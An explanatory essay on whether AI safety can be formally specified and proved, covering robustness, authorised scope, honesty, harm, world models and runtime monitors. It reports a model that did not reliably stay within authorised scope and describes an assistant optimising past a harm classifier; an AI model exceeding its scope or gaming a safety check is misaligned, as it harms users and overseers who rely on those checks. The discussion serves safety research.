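Changes too faint for people to see can make a neural network misclassify a picture, and attackers can search for such changes. Robustness rules them out near a chosen picture x. If f(x) is the class that the network assigns to x, the property is:

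*For every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x).*

The network receives a picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. The expression ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change in any of these numbers, so ε (epsilon) limits how much each number may change.

This probably became the standard target because it uses the network's own answer at x as the reference, so nobody has to define a cat or a pedestrian. The formula also fits any classifier and consists of simple inequalities, which suit automatic verifiers.

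*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes an annual contest between such verifiers. For each property, a verifier has a limited time to prove it or find a counterexample. One set of tasks used small pictures made of 3,072 numbers and let each number move up or down by at most 1/255, a single step of brightness. Even if the numbers move only in whole steps, a typical picture has about 3^3072 permitted versions, a 1,466-digit number. A proof covers all of these versions, which would be impossible to test one by one.

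The largest network entered in 2025 was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. The verifiers did not necessarily prove many of its properties. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are difficult to verify. The small-picture tasks used two, which their designers deliberately kept shallow and narrow, with between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. A set of image-generating networks also included transformers, and the largest network in that set had 68 million parameters. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion, more than a thousand times as many as any network in the contest. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced another contest for July 2026. Its networks may have been larger, but it is very unlikely that they were a thousand times larger.

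Robustness doesn't require the answer at x to be right, so a network can be provably robust around a picture it misclassifies. The two small transformers classified only about 60% of unaltered test pictures correctly. Robustness also doesn't cover larger changes, such as a sticker on a road sign. It fits language badly, because adding "not" to a doctor's instruction is a small change that should change the answer.

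### Staying within authorised scope

An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions, such as opening files or sending messages. If Allowed(k) is the set of actions that somebody has authorised for task k, the property is:

*Every action that the agent takes on task k is in Allowed(k).*

An authorization engine like Cedar can enforce this once the set exists, so again nobody needs a proof about the model. But the set is hard to write. Suppose an administrator asks an agent to free some disk space. If the agent is allowed to delete anything in a folder, it could delete the only copy of the patient records. If it is allowed to delete only the files on a list, the administrator has to do most of the choosing herself. The scope she intends depends on what she would have agreed to, and no list of permissions fully captures that.

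OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. It shelved the release in September after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Such tests don't require a formal definition of scope. Testers need only a task, a record of what the agent did, and a judgement about whether it exceeded its scope. The results can justify stopping a release, but they can't guarantee that a later model will stay within scope. A prover would need a general formal definition of scope to supply that guarantee, and none seems to exist. OpenAI could still prove that a barrier around the model enforces a particular list of permissions.

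### Honesty

A model is honest, roughly, if it asserts only what it believes. One way to write this is:

*If M asserts a statement s, then B(s) ≥ 0.9.*

Here B(s) is the probability that the model assigns to s. Nobody knows how to read B reliably from a large network. Asking the model doesn't solve this, because its reply is another assertion that may be dishonest. The formula also permits misleading truths. For example, a model could describe a drug's benefits and omit its side effects while assigning a high probability to every statement it makes.

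It is easier to require that the model's assertions be true, at least on subjects where somebody can establish the truth independently. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". Accuracy differs from honesty, since an honest adviser can be mistaken, a liar can say something true by accident, and a system that always answers "don't know" counts as accurate.

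### Harmful advice

Dalrymple and colleagues use "never give harmful advice" to show how hard a specification for a chatbot can be. One version concerns effects:

*Whenever M gives advice a in conversation c, the probability that a leads to harm is at most δ.*

The limit δ (delta) on the probability of harm might be one in a million. To calculate that probability, a verifier needs a detailed model of the world, including people and biology. For example, whether "take an aspirin" harms somebody depends on her stomach, her other medicines and whether she follows the advice.

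The other version requires only that M never give advice it believes to be harmful. This needs no model of the patient, but like a specification of honesty, it needs a way to read M's beliefs. It is also a weaker requirement, since M could mistake a poison for a medicine, recommend it, and still meet the specification.

Both versions use the word "harm", and people disagree about what it covers. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham, 2025) reports that safety engineers have for decades used it to mean physical harm to people, property and the environment. Governments and researchers increasingly want AI safety to cover more, including the ways AI reinforces harms built into society. Anyone writing a specification has to choose which of these harms to include.

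People who agree on what counts as a bad outcome can still disagree about who caused it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) compares two families of formal definitions of harm. A decision harms someone on the causal account if it causes the harm she suffers, and on the counterfactual account if she would have been better off without it. Suppose an assistant tells a patient to skip a dose and she falls ill, but a power cut had already spoiled the medicine in her fridge. The advice might count as harmful on the causal account but not on the counterfactual one, because the spoiled dose wouldn't have helped her.

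These definitions are precise enough for mathematics, but they depend on a causal model, and *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* also assumes that experiments already track a variable for how good each outcome is. To apply the definitions to a real conversation, someone still has to supply the causal model and that variable.

The same advice can help both defenders and attackers, which further complicates a formal statement of safety. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) model a defender, an attacker and an AI that gives public advice. They prove that helping the defender involves a fundamental tradeoff when the attacker can also read the advice. For instance, a description of a weakness in a hospital's network helps both the engineer who repairs it and the thief who exploits it. A specification based only on the advice's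 wording can't distinguish between these two cases.

Researchers can still write exact formulas around an undefined idea of harm. *SEAM* (2026), a test for AI agents that operate a computer, uses tasks in which neither the instruction nor any single screen is harmful, but all of them together are:

*harm(I) = false; harm(oᵢ) = false for every screen oᵢ; harm(I, o₁, …, oₙ) = true.*

For example, a user might ask for a cake for a colleague when one page mentions the colleague's nut allergy and another shows that the cake contains almonds. The logic is exact, but harm(·) means whatever a careful human reader would judge harmful. That is good enough for testing a limited number of tasks, but a proof about every possible task would need a definition of harm that doesn't depend on a reader's judgment.

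### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Companies can replace "harmful" with a proxy that is easier to measure, such as the score that a trained classifier gives each answer. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy may match people's judgement in normal situations but differ from it once a system optimises for the proxy. This is Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

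Capability matters because a more capable assistant can search through more answers and find ones that the classifier wrongly passes. Suppose the classifier passes one harmful answer in 10,000. If an assistant drafts a single harmful answer by accident, the classifier will almost certainly stop it. Now suppose the assistant's training rewards it for keeping users talking, and the answers that do this best are harmful. If it can search through a million harmful variants, about 100 of them will pass. This can happen without any intent to deceive, as long as the assistant searches for high-scoring answers among those that the classifier permits.

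A proof doesn't help here, because the statement "every answer that M sends passes the classifier" is true throughout. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate to remain reliable for a system that is good at optimising or planning. A rough proxy can therefore work well for a weak model and fail for its successor, even with the same proxy and proof.

### When the statement exists but the proof costs too much

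Researchers have also tried to prove things about what happens inside a network, where the obstacle was the amount of computation required. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) trained very small transformers to pick out the largest of a few numbers and proved lower bounds on how often the transformers were right. The specification was trivial because there is no dispute about which number is largest.

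The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible input and count the correct answers. With 64 possible numbers in each of four positions, this takes about 16.8 million runs. The same method is impossible in practice for a language model, because a prompt of 1,000 words or word fragments from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^5000 possibilities. Gross and colleagues instead used an understanding of how the network works internally to cover many inputs at once. A more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds, but the small parts of the network that they couldn't explain added up and weakened the results.

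Dougherty considers the research close to a negative result. By Dougherty's account, even on a toy problem, the work needed for the proofs grew only slightly more slowly than the cube of the network's width, so a network 100 times as wide would need nearly a million times the work. The proofs were numerical arguments in ordinary machine-learning software, and nobody had yet tried to put them into Lean or Rocq. Dougherty considered the approach the last chance to verify neural networks before AI becomes dangerous, and now knows fewer and fewer people who are trying. Verifiers for image networks have continued to improve, but Dougherty sees little serious effort to adapt them to transformers. This is consistent with the 2025 contest, where the designers of the small-image tasks heavily simplified their transformers.

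Cheap proving might change this less than its price suggests, because a proof that costs a dollar to find can still require an enormous calculation to check. In this research, that calculation was the main expense. A very capable AI might find shorter proofs by understanding the network better, so Dougherty's pessimism may be premature. Even then, the gain would be in properties like robustness and accuracy on a defined task. We can't work out how hard it would be to prove that a model won't give harmful advice, because nobody has formally stated what the proof should show.

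### Claimed proofs that safety can't be guaranteed

Panigrahy and Sharan claim that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. Their main example is an AI called A that judges whether a program always finishes. It answers "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know". In the simplest case, where A always gives an answer and gives the same one each time, the proof goes as follows:

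1. Write a program G that asks A about G itself.
2. If A answers "well-behaved", G runs forever. Otherwise G stops at once.
3. If A did answer "well-behaved", the answer would be false. So an accurate A never gives this answer.
4. G therefore always stops, and anybody who assumes that A is accurate can prove it.

A person who trusts A can thus solve a problem that A can't. The argument, adapted from one by Kurt Gödel, is sound, but it defines its terms much more strictly than ordinary usage does. "Trust" means assuming outright that A is accurate, whereas most people who trust a doctor allow for some mistakes. "Human-level reasoning" means being able to solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution, including puzzles about the system itself, so a system that fails on a single contrived program doesn't qualify. An earlier version of the paper used "safe" for "accurate"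 and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for "human-level reasoning", which made the result sound much more alarming.

Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that the result concerns the worst case and that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also extend it to a system that judges whether programs are "harmless", which they define as never entering certain pre-defined harmful states. The theorem therefore applies only after someone has specified harm. It limits what a verifier can decide about a specification, but doesn't show that a specification is impossible to write. A company could also refuse to run any program for which its verifier answers "don't know", which would exclude G with little loss.

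Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, makes a claim that bears more directly on specifications. Robin Young, a computer scientist at Cambridge, treats harm as a random variable O and the AI's specification as another variable I. The entropy H(O) measures how uncertain people are about whether a situation is harmful before they consult the specification. The mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's claim is that, whenever harm is ambiguous or depends on context,

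I(O; I) < H(O),

so no specification captures harm completely.

The weak point is the strict inequality, because a standard theorem of information theory gives only "less than or equal to". Young gets the strict version by also assuming that harm is "external" to the specification, and the impossibility in *What is Harm?* (Young, 2025) likewise applies to systems where harm is defined outside their specifications. That assumption doesn't guarantee a strict inequality. The result of a coin toss is external to a notebook and uncertain in advance, yet somebody who writes it down captures it completely. The inequality is strict only if some uncertainty about harm remains after people have read the specification, which is nearly the conclusion. Young describes incompleteness in a reasonable way, and medicine's long failure to define harm is decent evidence for it, but the mathematics adds little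 to that evidence.

Incomplete specifications can also differ greatly in safety. Young proposes the ratio I(O; I)/H(O) to measure how good a specification is. Suppose half of all actions are harmful. One specification blocks every harmful action and also 20% of the harmless ones. Another permits every harmless action and also 20% of the harmful ones. Both score about 0.61, although only the first prevents all the harm.

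Young's other result concerns an AI that checks whether it has understood its instructions. In *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (2025), each ambiguous term has two possible meanings, and the problem is to decide whether some choice of meanings satisfies all the constraints. With 30 such terms there are about a billion combinations. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. But the solvers behind tools such as Dafny routinely handle many NP-complete problems, because the cases that engineers meet are often easier than the worst case. A greater difficulty is that the AI could find an interpretation that satisfies all the constraints but isn't the intended one.

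### Learned concepts and cautious rules

The constructive replies accept that nobody will write a complete definition of harm. One is to put a learned concept inside a logical formula, as at level 4 of Dalrymple and colleagues' ladder. For a medical assistant, the rule might be:

*The system sends answer a in conversation c only if N(c, a) < 0.01.*

N is a network trained to estimate the probability that doctors would call the answer harmful. A prover can show that nothing bypasses the rule, and testers can measure how accurate N is. If they check 3,000 randomly chosen harmful answers and N misses none, they can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000. That figure holds only for answers like the ones they tested, so it can become meaningless if an assistant searches for N's mistakes.

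More examples don't always make a learned concept precise either. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even an infinite supply of most kinds of data is compatible with several accounts of what a person wants. For example, a man who drinks tea every afternoon may love tea, dislike coffee or want company in the kitchen.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a way to handle such ambiguity. People describe the harmful event in ordinary language, and the system assigns a probability to each of several interpretations of that description. Suppose an action has a 0.1% chance of harm under the most likely interpretation, which has a probability of 60%. The chance of harm is 1% under a second interpretation, with a probability of 30%, and 40% under a third, with a probability of 10%. The weighted average is about 4.4%. A system with a 1% limit would therefore refuse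 the action, but it would go ahead if it used only the most likely interpretation.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* proves bounds on the probability that training produces a system whose actions raise the odds of a given harmful event by more than a set amount, compared with a system that always abstains. It concedes that a definition of harm that withstood optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but argues that its design can work with an imperfect definition, provided the predictor is honest about its uncertainty and has no stake in the outcome. Under those conditions, nothing in the system searches for gaps in the definition, which is an advantage over a classifier that an assistant is trying to get past.

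Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest conservative conditions, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary, and which rule out many safe actions. Their examples include an AI with no incentive to influence the outside world or to find out anything about it. A simpler example is a medical assistant that may only quote passages from approved leaflets. This condition is easy to state and enforce without defining harm in general. But somebody has to argue that a condition is sufficient, and this one isn't, because the assistant could quote the leaflet for the wrong drug.

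Young recommends physical limits of this kind for robots, including bounds on speed, force and reach that hold whatever the software does. A circuit breaker trips when the current is too high, and no argument can prevent that. Chatbots have no obvious counterpart to these limits, because they act only through words, and the same words can be harmless or dangerous.

Another cautious condition is corrigibility, which means that an AI lets people correct it or switch it off. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* summarises a paper that states this property mathematically and proves guarantees for it over many steps, even when the AI sees only part of its surroundings. Such a specification deliberately leaves out most human values, but it gives people a chance to stop an AI that is doing harm if they notice in time.

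## Whether the environment can be modelled well enough for a proof to matter

A prover needs only a robot's program to show that the program never commands a speed above 20 centimetres per second. To show that the robot rarely knocks anybody over, the prover also needs a description of the floor, the motor and the people in the room. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise distinguish a system's outputs from the outcomes they lead to. A specification of outcomes needs a world model, and most of the harms people fear from AI are outcomes.

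### How a modelling error gets into the guarantee

The prover takes the world model as a premise, so the guarantee doesn't cover anything the model leaves out, such as the rising moon that a US early-warning radar mistook for a missile attack in 1960. Similarly, a proof that a robot never slips on a dry floor is still valid when the floor is wet, but it doesn't show that the robot won't slip then. A better prover would only find the same proof sooner.

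Steve Omohundro gives the example of Rowhammer, a real attack in which a program accesses certain memory cells repeatedly until bits in nearby cells flip, which can expose secret keys. Designers treat a memory cell as keeping its value until a program changes it. A proof that a program never reveals its keys normally relies on the same assumption, so it doesn't cover this attack.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound on the damage such errors can do. Suppose somebody has proved that a system stays safe for n steps according to the model, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε (epsilon) at each step. The system then stays safe in the real world with probability at least

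(1 − ε)^n.

The model is right at each step with probability at least 1 − ε, and the proof applies if the model is right at all n steps. For 10,000 steps, the lower bound on the probability that the proof applies is about 0.99 if ε is 0.000001, but only about 0.37 if ε is 0.0001. A robot that chooses ten actions a second takes 10,000 steps in less than 17 minutes. To keep the bound at 0.99 for a year of continuous operation, ε would have to be about 3 in 100 billion.

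The bound can understate safety, since many wrong predictions do no harm, but it can also overstate it. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if ε limits the chance of an error at each step given that all earlier predictions were correct. If ε is only the overall error rate at each step, the lower bound on the probability of making no errors in n steps is 1 − nε. With 10,000 steps and an ε of 0.0001, that bound is zero, so it guarantees nothing.

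### How anyone could know epsilon

Testing is the obvious way to estimate ε. Dalrymple and colleagues say that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without help from its test driver, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles under the same conditions. This is fairly weak evidence, because a car that averages one failure per million miles would still pass the test 37% of the time. For 95% confidence, the car would need about three million miles without a failure.

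By the same calculation, the robot's testers would need about 300 years of error-free predictions, or one year from each of 300 robots, to be 95% confident that ε is as low as 3 in 100 billion. But if 300 robots had run for a year without hurting anybody, that record would already support a yearly risk below about 1%, without a proof. The model is more useful when the company changes the design, because a well-tested model of floors and motors can be reused for the next robot.

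Theory can also justify more confidence in a design than counting failures does. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better understanding of engineering later cut the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Engineers did not have to build thousands of copies of each new bridge to find out whether it would stand.

Test results hold only while conditions stay the same. For example, human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them. Dalrymple and colleagues think people should assume that powerful AI will itself create unfamiliar situations. Goodhart's law also applies. A capable planner will find actions that look good only because the model is wrong, so an ε measured with a less capable robot may be much too low for a more capable one.

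Yu (2026) surveys 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models* and concludes that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish safety, since errors can enter anywhere from the sensors to later updates and lead to unsafe decisions. Average accuracy can also mislead because a model could predict an empty corridor perfectly all day and fail only when a child runs out.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) studies safety filters that use a learned world model to judge which situations are dangerous. Errors in the model can make the filter block harmless actions or, worse, become overconfident in unsafe situations. The paper proposes estimating the model's error from live observations and adjusting the safety judgement accordingly. This should help with errors that show up before an accident, but the error estimate could also be wrong.

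### Dickson's five objections

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) doubts that anybody will soon have good enough models for the AI threats that matter most. He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, so a proof about the physical world can at best cover a rough approximation of it for a short time. In his example, engineers verified the onboard software of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, but the proof didn't cover a short circuit or the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would have lowered the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

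He also objects that biology and chemistry have no complete set of formal rules, and that simulating living things in detail is far out of reach. In 2022 researchers simulated a single very simple cell, with two billion atoms, for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and an illness can last for years. The developer of a chatbot that might spread misinformation wouldn't even know whose mind to model, because a user could post the chatbot's answer anywhere.

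Even a simulation with perfect rules needs data about its starting state. Scientists at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain in 2024, and the data took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would need 1.4 million petabytes. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that only exact predictions need complete data. For example, you can show that a room stays below 50 degrees without knowing where each air molecule is. This is a good answer for temperature, but extending it to other harms depends on finding a similar shortcut for each one.

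Dickson also expects AI to help with proving much sooner than with modelling. Experts have already spent millions of hours on these models, so he doubts that expert-level AI would transform the work, and he thinks superhuman AI would come too late. This is his most speculative claim. AI provers have improved greatly since 2024, as he expected, and AI could speed up modelling too. But measuring cells and people takes laboratory time, no matter how fast the AI is.

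Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, this would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. However, to carry out a plan, the AI needs an accurate model only of the path it has chosen, whereas a guarantee has to cover everything the AI might do.

Finally, Dickson asks how a buyer can tell that her machine is the one the proof describes. It may contain a faulty transistor or a secret back door, and a chatbot's users can't inspect the machine. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes cryptographic checks and tamper-resistant hardware, which could tie a certificate to a particular device. Somebody would still have to check that the factory built the device as designed.

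Some of the disagreement is about how strong a guarantee has to be. Defenders of guaranteed safe AI point out that it allows for a small probability of failure. Dickson answers that even a 1% chance of failure is unacceptable for a machine that might produce a biological weapon, so the model of the environment has to be nearly perfect. That is right for catastrophes, but a proven 1% limit on the chance of failure could be worth having for a robot that occasionally drops a parcel.

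### What known physics can settle

Omohundro replied to Dickson that people already have a complete formal account of the physics of everyday life. He relied on the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together cover all ordinary experience. The exceptions involve black holes, the early universe or energies above about 10^11 electronvolts, while a chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts. Omohundro also pointed to engineers' models of fluids, metals and circuits.

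Another participant objected that engineers don't derive most of these models from the underlying physical laws. They make different simplifications for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, take many of the numbers from measurements, and build in large margins for whatever the models leave out. The participant argued that somebody who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze couldn't predict the kinds of ice that form under pressure. A third participant replied that an impossibly powerful computer could calculate the right freezing point from the known laws.

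Both of these replies can be true, but automated proving requires equations that a real computer can use. Omohundro says that engineers get their models and parameters from a combination of physics and experiments. Physics can justify an extremely small ε for the claim that energy is conserved, but not for the claim that a particular weld will hold. Dalrymple and colleagues also concede that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

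Omohundro has a better point about simulation, which is only one way to prove something about the future. Take a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k. If x is its distance from the resting point, v its speed and a its acceleration, then ma = −kx. Its energy is

E = ½mv² + ½kx².

The energy E changes at the rate v(ma + kx), which is zero, so it stays constant and the weight can never move further than √(2E/k) from its resting point. Proving this limit doesn't require calculating the weight's path. The limit still holds with friction, which only removes energy, but not if someone pushes the weight. Nobody knows a similar law for a person's opinions or a large neural network. Omohundro accepts that the behaviour of intelligent systems is hard to predict in detail, and would rather prove that they stay within set constraints.

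Somebody also has to choose how detailed the model should be. In 2024 a container ship lost power and struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. Omohundro asked what designs guaranteed to protect against such accidents would be worth. A reader answered that it is impossible to prove from basic physics that the ship won't lose power, but trivial to prove it from a circuit diagram, because power sources in the diagram never fail. A useful model has to list possible failures, and the proof will cover only those.

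### A bug on somebody else's server

Software seems easier to model than ships, since a computer can hold an exact copy of it. Some properties, such as never writing outside the program's own memory, need no model of the surroundings because the proof covers every possible input. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications that hold in all possible worlds highest among world models, above models derived from physics, models that experts have audited and simulators that nobody can inspect.

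This doesn't work for the earlier example of a program that must never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database. The participant who raised it in the discussion of Dickson's essay had in mind a series of ordinary requests, so banning suspicious ones wouldn't help. The program's owner could forbid all contact, which would make most programs useless, or assume that every database works as its manual describes. But then the model would omit the bug, and the program could still trigger it.

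### Two specifications for a DNA synthesiser

A DNA synthesiser is a machine that makes DNA to order. Much of the argument about world models concerns two different specifications for it. One is:

*The machine never makes a sequence on this list.*

Engineers can write this specification today. DNA is a string of four letters, so the software only has to compare strings, and the list can include near matches. The world model covers only the machine. Its chemistry has to produce the sequence the software approved, and nobody must be able to bypass the check.

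Omohundro suggests a stricter rule to deal with dangerous sequences that nobody has listed. The machine would make only sequences digitally signed by a trusted authority, and it would erase its cryptographic keys if somebody tampered with it. The proof still contains no biology, because people or institutions decide which sequences to sign. A researcher with a new, harmless sequence would have to wait for approval.

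The other specification is:

*The machine never makes anything harmful to people.*

Dickson attacks the broad version, which needs a predictive biology that nobody has yet. One reader complained that he had ignored the narrower proposal, but this is only partly fair, because Dalrymple and colleagues state both. In the narrower version, the machine has the easy task of refusing certain pathogens. In their broader example, it has to reject any sequence that could be used to make pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances that damage health. They ask for a conservative limit on that risk rather than certainty, but setting the limit would still require a model of biology. Dickson's criticism is therefore strong against the broad version and mostly irrelevant to the narrower one.

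*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests something in between. A virus has to enter human cells to infect them, so a prover could pair each protein the virus encodes with each protein on the surface of human cells and check whether the two could help the virus get in. If a virus had 30 proteins and human cells had 3,000 kinds on their surface (invented numbers), there would be 90,000 pairs to check, which is far easier than simulating a body for years.

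If no pair could let the virus in, the machine would be allowed to make the sequence. The test would also block some helpful gene therapies. It covers only infection, so a sequence that encodes a poison might pass. The essay concedes that the larger defence system, which would build on this test, is too hard for current technology.

### Models that allow for ignorance

The virus test is deliberately pessimistic, since it treats every virus that might enter a cell as dangerous. Proponents call this kind of model a sound overapproximation, meaning it covers everything that might happen in the real world and usually more. It can be correct without being exact, like the claim that a room stays below 50 degrees.

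The same idea could also be used to model people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anybody can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, and they note that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They instead suggest a nondeterministic model, which lists what a person might do without giving probabilities. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe for every action on that list.

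Suppose the arm of the robot that helps an elderly man at home moves at 0.2 metres per second and takes half a second to stop. The proof needs no theory of what the man wants or where he is going, because the model allows him to move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. In half a second, he and the arm can get at most 1.1 metres closer, so an arm that begins to stop when he is 1.1 metres away will always be still before they touch.

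But the model is wrong if he falls, because a person falling one metre reaches about 4.4 metres per second. Raising the limit to 4.5 covers this fall but increases the stopping distance to 2.35 metres, so the robot could hardly work in a small kitchen while he is there. Under either limit, it could never put a cup of tea into his hand. If the model sets no limit on his speed, only an arm that never moves is provably safe. A better prover can't change this, because the safety claim is false in the model for any arm that moves.

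This problem is worse for an AI that talks to people. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anybody would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. If the model allows every possible reaction to a sentence, some of those reactions will be harmful, and the AI could be proved safe only if it stayed silent. Excluding any reaction would require evidence that no user will ever have it.

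Designers can also state their uncertainty as a probability. If they think there is a 1% chance that none of their models is right, the proof can't support a claim of more than 99% safety, which is far too weak for a household robot with a limit of one accident in a million. Including this uncertainty makes the guarantee more accurate, but strengthening it requires better evidence about the world.

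### Catching errors while the system runs

Dalrymple and colleagues would also monitor the system in use and switch to a simpler backup when observations stop matching the model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design with two controllers, an advanced one for normal operation and a cautious one that can return the system to safety. The verifier only has to show that the cautious controller could still recover the system over the next two steps or so. If a further step would make recovery impossible, the cautious controller takes over.

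Suppose the model is wrong once in 10,000 steps and the monitor catches 99% of the errors in time. Harmful errors then occur at most once in a million steps, and the earlier bound for 10,000 steps rises from 0.37 to 0.99. This works only if a safe fallback exists, such as a car slowing down and pulling over. There is no such fallback once a virus has left the laboratory.

The guarantee depends on the model, and the monitor checks whether the model still fits. One critic's remark that planning for such monitoring would be "entirely pointless" if there were really a guarantee is therefore too harsh. But the remark does support the complaint in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a proof leaves a difficult gap between the specification and reality. Much of the safety in this design comes from the monitor and the backup, which would be useful even without a proof.

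How useful a proof is depends on how well the system's environment can be modelled. One participant in the discussion of Dickson's essay pointed to ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. Researchers verified part of it using a simplified model in which aircraft respond correctly to commands and have no mechanical faults, and studied many of the problems they found in simulations. The positions and speeds of aircraft follow a few well-understood laws, so the model is useful even though real aircraft sometimes break down.

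*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the approach suits fields with solid science and little chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and that it isn't promising for chatbots. It is also a poor fit wherever the result depends on what individual people do, unless their actions average out. A grid operator can estimate an upper limit on a city's electricity demand without predicting when any one household will boil a kettle. But the averaging works only while households act independently. An attacker who switched on thousands of internet-connected heaters at once could push demand past the modelled limit.
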